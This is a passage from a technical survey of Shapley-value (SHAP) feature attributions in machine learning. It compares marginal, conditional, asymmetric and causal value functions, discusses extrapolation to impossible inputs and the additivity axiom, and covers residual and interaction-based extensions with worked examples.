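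Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared these approaches in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. In simulations, methods that assumed the correct distribution were usually the most accurate. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend either a method that learns to generate realistic values for the absent features, or separate regressions of the same type as the model being explained. Assuming independence worked well when the features were independent but was often the worst choice when they were strongly dependent.

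For real data nobody knows the true conditional scores, so Olsen and colleagues used each method's estimate of $v(S)$ to predict the model's output and averaged the error over coalitions. Smaller errors are better, but even a perfect estimate would have some error, because the known features don't fully determine the output. The table compares the method that assumes independence with the most accurate one on each dataset.

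| Data | Features | Error assuming independence | Lowest error | Processor time for lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (shellfish) | 7 | 8.67 | 1.17 | 2 minutes |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 2 seconds |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 9 hours |
| Census income | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 35 days |

Exact matching had failed for Sundararajan and Najmi on the same diabetes records. Simple linear regressions, one per coalition, were among the best methods on these data and took two seconds, so sparse data need not rule out conditional scores. Computing time can grow with more features, as it did on the census data. Their 14 features form 16,382 coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones, and the most accurate method fitted a separate model for each. A neural network that generates the absent values was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.027, but still took five and a half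 days.

Much of this computing time is for training, which needs to happen only once. In a simulation with eight features, explaining 250 predictions by drawing samples from a normal distribution took 37 minutes, because the program had to run the model almost 16 million times. One of the regression methods took about 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 predictions in half a second.

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid most of the training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes a new table of data as input and makes predictions from it without further training, so the same network works for every coalition. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons. In the others, it was only slightly less accurate than the best method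 and took a fraction of the time. They tested only datasets with few enough features to evaluate every coalition. With many more features, a program would again have to sample coalitions, which adds another source of error.

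## Inputs that could not occur

Marginal scores give zero to a feature that the model never uses, but they can depend on the model's output for inputs that never occur in reality. This is because computing the scores involves combining some values from the input with values from other cases.

The effect appears with just two yes-or-no features that always agree. Each equals 1 in half of the cases, so only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ all return 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, so they cannot be distinguished using real data, however much there is. Yet their marginal scores at (1, 1) are (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4), respectively.

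### Three models with the same predictions

The marginal worths come from running each model on the inputs in the second column, which are equally likely within each row.

| Known features | Inputs to the model | Model $x_1$ | Model $x_2$ | Model $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
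| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the program draws both features from the same case, so the pair is real. In the next two rows, it fixes one feature at 1 and draws the other from the data, which produces an impossible pair half the time. In the product model, each feature adds nothing if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so each scores 1/4.

The dependence on impossible inputs is easy to write down. Take any model that returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), and let $a$ be its output for (1, 0) and $b$ its output for (0, 1). Its marginal scores at (1, 1) are

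$$\phi_1=\frac{1+a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{1-a+b}{4}.$$

The two scores always add up to 1/2, but the split depends only on $a-b$, the difference between two outputs that nobody can check against data. For instance, the model $x_1+2(x_1-x_2)$ agrees with the other three on real data, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. It has $a=3$ and $b=-2$, so its scores are 1.5 and −1.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues describe the general case, in which the features obey a constraint such as $x_1-x_2=0$. A modeller can then add the left-hand side of the constraint to any of the model's inputs without changing any prediction on real data. This addition generally changes the marginal scores but not the conditional ones, so all of these models have the conditional scores (1/4, 1/4) already found for the model $x_1$.

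A defender of marginal scores can reply that the models are different functions. If the features are readings from two redundant sensors, an engineer may well want to know which sensor the model relies on, in case one fails. That is a fair point, but neither sensor is a better predictor than the other in these data. A decision tree fitted to them needs only one split, on either feature, so the fitting program has to use some tie-breaking rule to choose. The marginal scores then give all the credit to the chosen feature.

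### A column computed from other columns

Analysts often add features that they calculate from existing ones. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with two normally distributed features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a third that is their product, $X_3=X_1X_2$. To calculate the marginal value of knowing $X_1$ and $X_2$, a program must draw $X_3$ from the data independently of them. For the input (2, 1, 2), it might draw −0.5 and run the model on (2, 1, −0.5), which could not occur because the product of 2 and 1 is 2. Almost every draw produces an impossible input like this.

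Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent with mean zero and that $X_3 = X_1X_2$. A model that returns $x_3$ and one that returns $x_1x_2$ then make the same prediction for every input that can occur. At (2, 1, 2), the marginal scores are (0, 0, 2) for the first model and (1, 1, 0) for the second. The conditional scores are (1/3, 1/3, 4/3) for both, because $x_3$ alone determines the prediction, as do $x_1$ and $x_2$ together. So $x_3$ adds the full 2 points in the four orders out of six in which it isn't last.

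Ordinary survey data contain similar constraints. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) cite a census dataset with one column for marital status and another for a person's relationship to the household. Filling in absent features separately can produce a person who is "never married" in the first column and a "husband" in the second.

### How models behave away from their data

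Impossible inputs can do harm because flexible models often make unreasonable predictions for them, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. They studied permutation importance, a measure older than SHAP that shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much accuracy the model loses. Shuffling creates the same kind of artificial combination as marginal SHAP. If a model uses sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

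Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so they knew the correct ranking. The first five features had a weight of 1. When all ten were independent, random forests (which average many decision trees), neural networks and linear regression ranked them correctly. They then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly.

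A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, which had a correlation of 0.9 with a second feature, $x_2$. The data lay close to the diagonal of a square, but shuffling spread the test points over the whole square. Near the diagonal, the random forest's output depended only on $x_1$. In the empty corners, each tree predicted the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf, and those cases could come from either end of the diagonal. The forest's output there varied with $x_2$, which made $x_2$ look important. Neural networks failed in a different way, as a hundred of them fitted to such data disagreed much more in the corners than near the diagonal.

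Linear regression avoids this problem because it applies the same slopes everywhere, so slopes that are correct near the data are also correct far from it. This works only if the data determine the slopes. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, for example, the linear models $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ fit equally well.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested SHAP itself on 10,000 artificial cases of 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features showed the opposite value from the rest. An isolation forest, a method for finding unusual cases, detected these outliers with perfect accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five largest scores. Marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when noise was lowest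 and for two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional scores failed far less often.

The marginal calculation mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, so it creates new outliers when it is used to explain an existing one. That is a defect for an operator who wants to know why an alarm went off. However, the comparison somewhat favors conditional scores, because the researchers generated the data themselves and could sample from the exact conditional distributions.

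Model builders can also exploit this weakness. Slack and colleagues (2020), whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, built models that discriminate on real cases but look fair when tools like SHAP explain them.

### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar and colleagues call the choice of value function a "catch-22" because marginal scores depend on inputs unlike any the model was trained on, while conditional scores need a separate model of how the features are related. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that both kinds of score are meaningful when used for the right purpose. They describe marginal scores as "true to the model" and conditional scores as "true to the data". They illustrate the first with a loan study and the second with a leukaemia study, and they think most uses of explanation resemble the loan case.

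Their simulation with a linear model shows how the two versions part ways. The model is $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent, both versions give 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$, the marginal scores stay the same and the conditional scores become

$$\phi_1=1,\qquad \phi_2=2+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

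As the correlation approaches 1, the last two scores both approach 2.5. Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest that researchers could avoid the conflict by rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors. A program could then vary one factor at a time without creating an unrealistic input. But the explanation would be about those factors, which a borrower might find harder to understand than income and debt.

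The distinction explains why the two camps disagree, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about impossible inputs. The marginal scores of $x_1+2(x_1-x_2)$ are true to the model's formula, including the term $2(x_1-x_2)$, which has no effect on any real prediction and is of little use to a borrower. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues also deny that marginal scores are a controlled study of how a model works, because a neural network may behave erratically on the spliced inputs.

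### Staying on the data manifold

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only realistic inputs, and they call the set of these inputs the *data manifold*. In the example with two equal features, this set is (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their *on-manifold* Shapley values are conditional scores under another name, and their contribution was to estimate these scores for data with many features.

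They tried two of the approaches that Olsen, Glad and colleagues later compared: a neural network that generates the absent values, and one that predicts the model's output directly from the known features. The generating network can help explain any model that uses the same data, while the predicting network works for only one model. But direct prediction was more accurate on all four datasets and needed about a tenth as many runs of the model. On images of handwritten digits, the mean squared error in predicting the model's output was 0.045 with spliced images, 0.026 with generated ones and 0.012 with direct prediction. The resulting explanations showed the strokes of the digit more clearly than marginal ones did.

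On-manifold scores require enough data to estimate how the features vary together, and they don't require any knowledge of causes. If those estimates are good, the scores completely solve the problem of impossible inputs. But the engineer can't use them to determine which of two sensors the model reads.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Two other proposals bring in knowledge about the real world. Frye, Rowat and Feige start from conditional scores but stop treating all orders alike. Each order $\pi$ gets a weight $w(\pi)$ of at least zero, the weights add up to 1, and the *asymmetric Shapley value* of feature $i$ is

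$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is again the set of features ahead of $i$. Unequal weights keep efficiency, linearity and the dummy property but can break symmetry.

Counting only the orders that put causes before their effects, as with the copied feature, favours root causes. The user can reverse the rule to favour immediate causes. Either way, the user needs to know only part of the causal order. In the census data, Frye, Rowat and Feige required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. One order in 495 meets that condition. Averaged over the dataset, sex had a fairly small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric score, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which come later in the order.

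In the example with two equal features, suppose that $x_1$ causes $x_2$. Only the order $x_1$, $x_2$ counts, so $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0 in all three models, even the one that uses only $x_2$. The scores now depend on the user's causal beliefs, but they are still the same for models that agree on the data.

Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues give an example where it is hard to defend. A model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When it returns 1, each feature has an ordinary score of 1/4. If the user declares that $x_1$ comes before $x_2$ causally, the asymmetric scores become 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$, although the features are independent and $x_1$ has no effect on $x_2$.

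### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep the equal weights and change the value function instead:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\sum_{z}P\big(X_{\bar S}=z\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big)\,f(x_S,z).$$

Here $z$ runs over the possible values of the absent features, and an integral replaces the sum if those features are continuous. The formula looks like the one Janzing and colleagues used to justify marginal scores, but the *do* now applies to the real features rather than to the inputs of a program. Setting a real feature changes its effects but not its causes.

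One of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Suppose the yearly average is 10 degrees, winter days average 4 and autumn days 14, and each degree above the yearly average adds 100 rentals. For a day of 13 degrees, the model predicts 300 rentals above average in either season, and marginal scores attribute all 300 to the temperature. But 13 degrees is warm for winter and slightly cool for autumn.

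Setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature to 4 degrees, so knowing only the season is worth −600 relative to the average. Knowing the temperature is worth 300, with or without the season. The season therefore contributes −600 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Its score is the mean of the two, −300, and the temperature's score is +600. In autumn, the same calculation gives the season +200 and the temperature +100.

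Heskes and colleagues divide each score into a *direct* effect, which comes from giving the model the new value, and an *indirect* effect, which comes from the change in other features. The season's −300 is entirely indirect. Marginal scores contain only direct effects, so they leave out root causes that act through other features.

In this example, conditional scores would be the same as causal ones. They differ if the model uses the season and ignores the temperature, as a model of hotel bookings might. A warm day is more likely to be in summer, so temperature gets a nonzero conditional score. But heating the air wouldn't change the season, so temperature's causal score is zero.

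The table applies each proposal to the three models with equal features.

| Scores at (1, 1) | Model $x_1$ | Model $x_2$ | Model $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Asymmetric, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Causal, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| Causal, if a hidden cause sets both | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

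Better causal knowledge doesn't remove the need to extrapolate, so causal scores still differ between models that make the same predictions on real inputs. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_1$ to 1 also makes $x_2$ equal to 1, which gives a real input. Setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves $x_1$ at 0 half the time, so the program must run the model on (0, 1). Someone could perhaps force that combination, but the model was never trained on it. If a hidden cause sets both features, causal scores equal marginal ones and depend on both impossible inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0).

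Causal scores also require more information from the user than asymmetric ones. The paper *shapr* (2025), which describes an R and Python package that computes both, explains that both methods need a partial causal order, in which features that the user can't put in order form a group. For causal scores, the user must also state whether the features in each group are related because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. Setting one feature changes the others in its group only in the second case.

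### A causal argument for marginal scores

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues for marginal scores over conditional ones. With two features, if the first causes the second, the asymmetric scores are $v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)$ for the first and $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})$ for the second. If the second causes the first, the roles reverse. Averaging the two sets of scores gives the conditional Shapley values. Rozenfeld infers that conditional scores treat every correlation as a causal link running in both directions, and calls them fundamentally flawed for that reason. Marginal scores ignore the unknown causal links between features and count only the path from each input to the prediction.

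The averaging is correct for any value function, because the Shapley value with two players is by definition the average of a player's contribution over the two possible orders. The argument shows that conditional scores are a poor guide to causes, but it doesn't refute someone who reads $v(S)$ as the best guess at the model's output given the values in $S$, since that reading makes no causal claim.

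Rozenfeld regards extrapolation as a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and expects at least partial remedies. That is plausible for sparse data, but one of Rozenfeld's examples is a person under 16 with a driver's licence. Where the law forbids this, collecting more data won't produce such a person, and there is no right answer for the model to learn.

Even a correct account of what causes a model's output does not necessarily show what causes the outcome in the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the example of ice cream sales, which can help a model predict drownings without causing any. They studied the average change in a model's output when one feature goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. This change is nonzero for the direct causes of the outcome and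 only for them if four conditions hold, though few applications meet them all: the data include all relevant variables, no feature is an effect of the outcome, the model matches the true probabilities exactly, and the dependencies in the data mirror the causal structure.

### Recent work and software defaults

As recently as 2026, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* counted SHAP among the measures that force models to extrapolate, which is true of the marginal version. The paper proposed shuffling values only within limits that keep the new points close to the data, and reported that its restricted measures identified the important variables much more reliably.

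In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) construct confidence intervals for average SHAP scores. They use the marginal value function and replace the fitted model with the true average outcome for each input. Their theory assumes that every combination splicing can produce could also occur in the data. This assumption fails when two features always agree, because the input (1, 0) never occurs and so has no true average outcome to estimate.

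Whitehouse and colleagues also note that the marginal version has become dominant and that the most widely used packages compute it. In practice, which version a user gets depends on the type of model and on what the user supplies. For tree models, according to SHAP's documentation, the program computes marginal scores if the user passes a *background dataset*, a sample of cases for filling in absent features. Otherwise it uses Tree SHAP's original branch-weighting rule, described in the documentation as path-dependent. This automatic choice became the default in version 0.47, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's release notes. Before that, the default was the marginal version.

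For linear models, the SHAP package offers the marginal formula and an alternative that accounts for correlation. For tables, its standard tool fills in absent features with values from the background data, using at most 100 cases unless the user asks for more. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method for trees by default. Users who want properly conditional scores can use shapr, which the Norwegian institute Norsk Regnesentral (2026) still maintains.

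The path-dependent method is a poor substitute for conditional scores. When Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues ran it on their drug-use data, the results roughly followed the marginal scores but gave extra credit to the most predictive feature, because trees tend to split on such features first. Because the value function and reference data affect the scores, Sarpong and Commey want published studies to state which ones they used, so that readers can tell what the scores measure.

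## A product in which every feature gets the same score

When features are independent, the conditional and marginal value functions are the same, and filling in absent features never creates an impossible input, so neither of the last two objections applies. Kumar and colleagues argue that SHAP scores can still be uninformative. Their example is a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. All the features in an input then get the same score, whatever their values. With two features and the input (10, 0.1), the model returns 1 and each feature scores 0.5.

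### Why partial knowledge is worth nothing

For the model $f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d$, the worth of a coalition $S$ is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{j}X_j\;\Big|\;X_S=x_S\Big]=\Big(\prod_{j\in S}x_j\Big)\Big(\prod_{j\notin S}\mathbb{E}[X_j]\Big).$$

Because the features are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Each absent feature contributes a factor of zero to the second bracket, so $v(S)=0$ for every coalition except the full one, whose value is $f(x)$.

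In any order of arrival, the last feature therefore adds the whole of $f(x)$ and the others add nothing. Each feature comes last in one order out of $d$, so

$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)}{d}.$$

The inputs (1, 1), (−2, −0.5) and (1000, 0.001) also have a product of 1, and they too get scores of 0.5 and 0.5. (The three-factor product used against Theorem 1 was close to this case, since each of its features averaged nearly zero.)

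In a linear model, by contrast, when a feature with coefficient $\beta_i$ joins a coalition, $\beta_ix_i$ replaces $\beta_i\mathbb{E}[X_i]$, whichever features are already there. The feature's score is therefore $\beta_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, as in Linear SHAP. For the model $x_1+x_2$ at (10, 0.1), the scores are 10 and 0.1. Kumar and colleagues accept that these scores match intuition, since people commonly read a large coefficient as a sign of importance when the features are on similar scales. They object that SHAP's advocates recommend it for any kind of model, although its scores are easy to interpret only for sums.

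### The additivity axiom

Kumar and colleagues link this to additivity, the axiom about the sum of two games. Game theorists have long had doubts about it. In *A Course in Game Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) call it "mathematically convenient but hard to motivate", because people's behaviour in the combined game may be unrelated to their behaviour in either game alone. They also cite Luce and Raiffa (1957), who wrote that the axiom "strikes us as a flaw in the concept of value". Osborne and Rubinstein find it more attractive for sharing costs, where it means that the bill for two services is the sum of the separate bills.

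The usual objection to the additivity axiom is weak here, because explaining a model is more like sharing costs than bargaining. Features don't behave strategically, and additivity only means that a feature's score for a collection of decision trees is the sum of its scores for the individual trees.

Kumar and colleagues show what additivity contributes by describing another rule that satisfies all the axioms except that one. Features that never change the worth of any coalition get zero, and the rest share the total equally. (Their printed formula divides by the number of features that get zero, evidently by mistake.) For $x_1+x_2$ at (10, 0.1), this rule gives each feature 5.05. In their view, Shapley values are as uninformative for a product as this rule is for a sum, at least for someone who wants to know which input changes would move the prediction most.

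However, the equal scores in the product don't depend on additivity. All the features are interchangeable in that game, so symmetry makes their scores equal and efficiency makes each one $f(x)/d$. The alternative rule gives the same answer, as would any other symmetric rule that divides the full amount. The difference between 10 and 0.1 is lost in the value function, before any rule divides the total.

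Osborne and Rubinstein set a version of the alternative rule as an exercise, with a stronger dummy axiom under which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives that amount. Every feature of a linear model is such a player, so this rule gives sensible scores without additivity. For the model $10x_1+x_2$ at (1, 1), again with independent features that average zero, the scores are 10 and 1. But even a slight interaction between the features can make the scores unreasonable. If the model gains a small extra term, $0.02x_1x_2$, neither feature always adds the same amount, so the rule gives each half of 11.02, or 5.51. The Shapley values are 10.01 and 1.01, because additivity requires the small term to be divided separately and its shares added to the original scores.

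The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity, as Young did with strong monotonicity. Basteck and Huettner (2023) also find additivity less compelling than the other axioms, and in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* they replace it with two requirements about groups of players. A group's combined score must not rise when the group's own worth falls and nothing else changes. It also must not rise when worth moves around inside the group without changing the group's total worth or what outsiders add. They imagine a drug company that wants the treatment features in a health model to look important. Under the second requirement, the company can't raise those features' combined score by shifting explanatory worth from one to another. Only the Shapley value meets both requirements along with efficiency, symmetry and a zero score for players who add nothing,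 except in two-player games, where the requirements are too weak to rule out other values.

### Whether the equal split is a mistake

If no factor has any effect without the others, an equal split may be correct. A strip of land 10 metres long and 0.1 metres wide has an area of one square metre, and it would be odd to say the length contributed more to that area than the width did.

Osborne and Rubinstein describe a property, due to the game theorist Roger Myerson, that supports this view. Under *balanced contributions*, player $i$ loses as much when $j$ leaves the game as $j$ loses when $i$ leaves. The Shapley value is the only efficient rule with this property. In the product at (10, 0.1), either feature would score zero without the other, so each loses 0.5 when the other is removed. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the first feature would lose 0.9 and the second only 0.1.

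It is also unclear which unequal split would be better. $x_1$ has the larger value, which suggests that it should get the higher score. But raising $x_1$ by 1 increases the product by only 0.1, while raising $x_2$ by 1 increases it by 10, so anyone who wants to change the output would favour $x_2$. Raising either by 1% increases the output by 1%, which supports giving them equal scores.

The value function does lose some information, though, because it records only the average output. Suppose each feature has a standard deviation of 1. The output then has a standard deviation of 10 if we know only that $x_1=10$, and 0.1 if we know only that $x_2=0.1$. The average output is zero in both cases, so the value function doesn't distinguish them.

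I think the more serious loss concerns how the features work together.

The model $x_1+x_2$ also gets scores of 0.5 and 0.5 at the input (0.5, 0.5). Setting $x_1$ to zero halves the output of this model but reduces the product to zero. Equal scores are a defensible way to divide the total in both cases, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell the two models apart. Several researchers have therefore kept the Shapley value and looked for ways to report what it leaves out.

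### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures how far a feature is from adding the same amount to every coalition. It represents the coalitions as the corners of a cube with one dimension per feature. Each edge joins a coalition to the same coalition with one more feature, and its value is that feature's marginal contribution.

Write $\nabla v$ for the list of contributions on all the edges, and $\nabla_iv$ for the same list with every edge that doesn't belong to feature $i$ set to zero. The method finds the game $v_i$, with $v_i(\emptyset)=0$, whose own list $\nabla v_i$ is closest to $\nabla_iv$ by least squares. The worth of the full coalition in $v_i$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$, a result that Kumar and colleagues take from Stern and Tettenhorst. The *Shapley residual* is the part that doesn't fit:

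$$r_i=\nabla_iv-\nabla v_i .$$

For the two-factor product at (10, 0.1), the cube is a square with four edges. The best-fitting game for $x_1$ assigns 0.25 to $x_1$ alone, −0.25 to $x_2$ alone and 0.5 to the two together.

| Edge | $\nabla_1v$ | $\nabla v_1$ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ joins the empty coalition | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| $x_1$ joins $x_2$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $x_2$ joins the empty coalition | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
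| $x_2$ joins $x_1$ | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The length of the residual (the square root of the sum of squares) is 0.5, equal to the score. For $x_1+x_2$ at (0.5, 0.5), the scores are the same but both residuals are zero, so the residuals distinguish the two models.

A group of features also has a residual, which is the sum of its members' residuals. Kumar and colleagues compare $x_1+x_2+x_3$ with $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), where every feature scores 1 in both models. In the second model, the residual is zero for $x_1$ but nonzero for $x_2$ and $x_3$. The pair $\{x_2,x_3\}$ has a joint residual of zero, which means that these two features interact only with each other.

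Interactions can also make a feature's contributions cancel out. In another of their examples, a model admits applicants to a college if $g+d-2dg$ is positive, where $g$ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and $d$ is 1 or −1 for the two departments. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, but a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If the two features are independent and each averages zero, adding the woman's gender before her department raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and adding it after lowers the output from 1 to 0. Her gender's score is the average of these two changes, which is zero. The residual has a length of 1, so an auditor who checked it would have reason not to read that zero as "no effect".

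Kumar and colleagues found the same thing with real data when they trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. For one reading, the light level raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. Its score was the average of the two, −0.04, although it changed the prediction by much more than that in both cases.

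With the conditional value function, a residual can come from the data instead of the model. For the model $x_1+3x_2$ at (1, 1), with standardised normal features that have correlation $\alpha$, the scores are $1+\alpha$ and $3-\alpha$, and each residual has length $2\alpha$. Because the model is a plain sum, a large residual reflects only the correlation.

Computing residuals exactly requires the worth of every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that users might misread residuals, just as they misread Shapley values.

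### Scores for pairs and larger groups

A residual shows that a feature interacts with others, while *interaction scores* include the interaction in the explanation by scoring groups of features as well as single ones. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed in 2020, lets the user choose the largest group size, $k$, and its scores still add up to the total. With $k=2$, the two-factor product at (10, 0.1) gets 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair, which describes the model much better than 0.5 for each feature.

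With three factors and $k=2$, the original problem recurs with pairs. No single feature or pair is worth anything by itself, so the three pairs share the output equally. Raising $k$ to 3 gives all of it to the triple and zero to each pair. These scores are accurate, but a reader could take the zero for $\{x_1,x_2\}$ to mean that those two features never interact, when they do once $x_3$ is known. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a similar game, in which the residuals would reveal the interaction.

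### Main effects and shared interactions

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, go further and split the whole model into parts. A *main effect* $m_i(x_i)$ depends on one feature, a pair's interaction $m_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$ depends on two, and so on up to a term that depends on all $d$ features:

$$f(x)=m_\emptyset+\sum_im_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}m_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots+m_{1\ldots d}(x).$$

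Many such splits are possible, since one can move amounts between the terms without changing their sum. Hiabu and colleagues choose the one in which

$$m_S(x_S)=\sum_{V\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|V|}\,v(V),$$

where $v$ is the marginal value function. For a pair, this is $v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\emptyset)$, or what the two features add together beyond what each adds alone. The SHAP score is then

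$$\phi_i=m_i+\frac12\sum_{j}m_{ij}+\dots+\frac1d\,m_{1\ldots d}.$$

Each feature gets its own main effect and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. The terms $m_S$ are the weights on the simple games in the proof of Shapley's theorem.

When a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each average zero, its only nonzero term is the interaction among all $d$ features. That interaction equals $f(x)$, and SHAP splits it equally, so each feature's score is $f(x)/d$. This result depends on the features' averages as well as the formula. If the features average 1 instead, the same model at the same input can have large main effects.

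| Average of each feature | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | −0.9 | −8.1 | 4.95 | −4.95 |

In the second row the prediction equals the average output, so the scores add up to zero. These scores are far from equal, so SHAP doesn't always give the factors of a product the same score.

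Hiabu and colleagues show how the decomposition explains a misleading score. Their model is $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, with standardised features whose correlation is 0.3. At (1, −0.7), the marginal score of $x_1$ is zero because its main effect of 0.4 and its half of the interaction, −0.4, cancel. Averaging the absolute SHAP scores over a dataset, a common way to rank features, would count this case as zero. They suggest adding the absolute sizes of the parts instead, which gives 0.8.

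A user can plot the main effects and pair interactions, which are functions that apply to every input. Two applicants with the same income have the same main effect of income, even if their SHAP scores for income differ. However, a model with ten features can have 1,023 terms besides the constant. Exact computation is practical when each interaction involves only a few features, as in a collection of shallow trees. If one tree uses features 1 and 2 and another uses features 3, 4 and 5, the program computes 10 averages instead of 31.

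Gevaert and Saeys extend the connection to other methods that explain a model by removing features. They show that three choices determine such a method: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to decompose it, and how to weight the resulting worths. Sharing interactions equally is part of the third choice, so a user can change it without changing the decomposition.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, study the conditional version, in which features may be correlated. They prove that one can always identify a model in a given set from its SHAP scores only if none of the models in the set has interactions in this decomposition. An analogous theorem holds for Faith-SHAP, another family of interaction scores. Scores for groups of up to $k$ features are sufficient only when no interaction involves more than $k$ features.

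They also propose a check. The user trains a *generalised additive model*, which adds up one curve per feature and has no interactions, on the same data. If this model is as accurate as the original, they consider the SHAP explanations generally trustworthy. If it is much less accurate, users should be wary. The product fails this check completely, because when the factors are independent and average zero, the best additive model predicts zero for every input. Additive models, sometimes with pair interactions, often do as well as more complex ones on tabular data, but Enouen and Liu report a large gap for images, where SHAP is also used.

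Passing the check is weaker evidence when features are correlated. Enouen and Liu prove that some additive models still have interactions in the conditional decomposition when this happens. For example, an additive model reproduces $x_1+3x_2$ perfectly, but with a correlation of 0.9 the conditional scores of $x_1+3x_2$ at (1, 1) are 1.9 and 2.1.

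## A decisive feature that scores zero

Contributions can also cancel for a feature that settles the prediction by itself. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a small regression tree with two yes-or-no features. If $x_1=1$, the output is 1. If $x_1=0$, the output is −1/2 when $x_2=0$ and 3/2 when $x_2=1$. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and it would still be 1 if $x_2$ changed. Yet the SHAP score is 0 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$.

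The features are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2, so every combination of values can occur and the conditional and marginal value functions agree.

| Known features | Possible outputs | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ only | 1, 1 | 1 |
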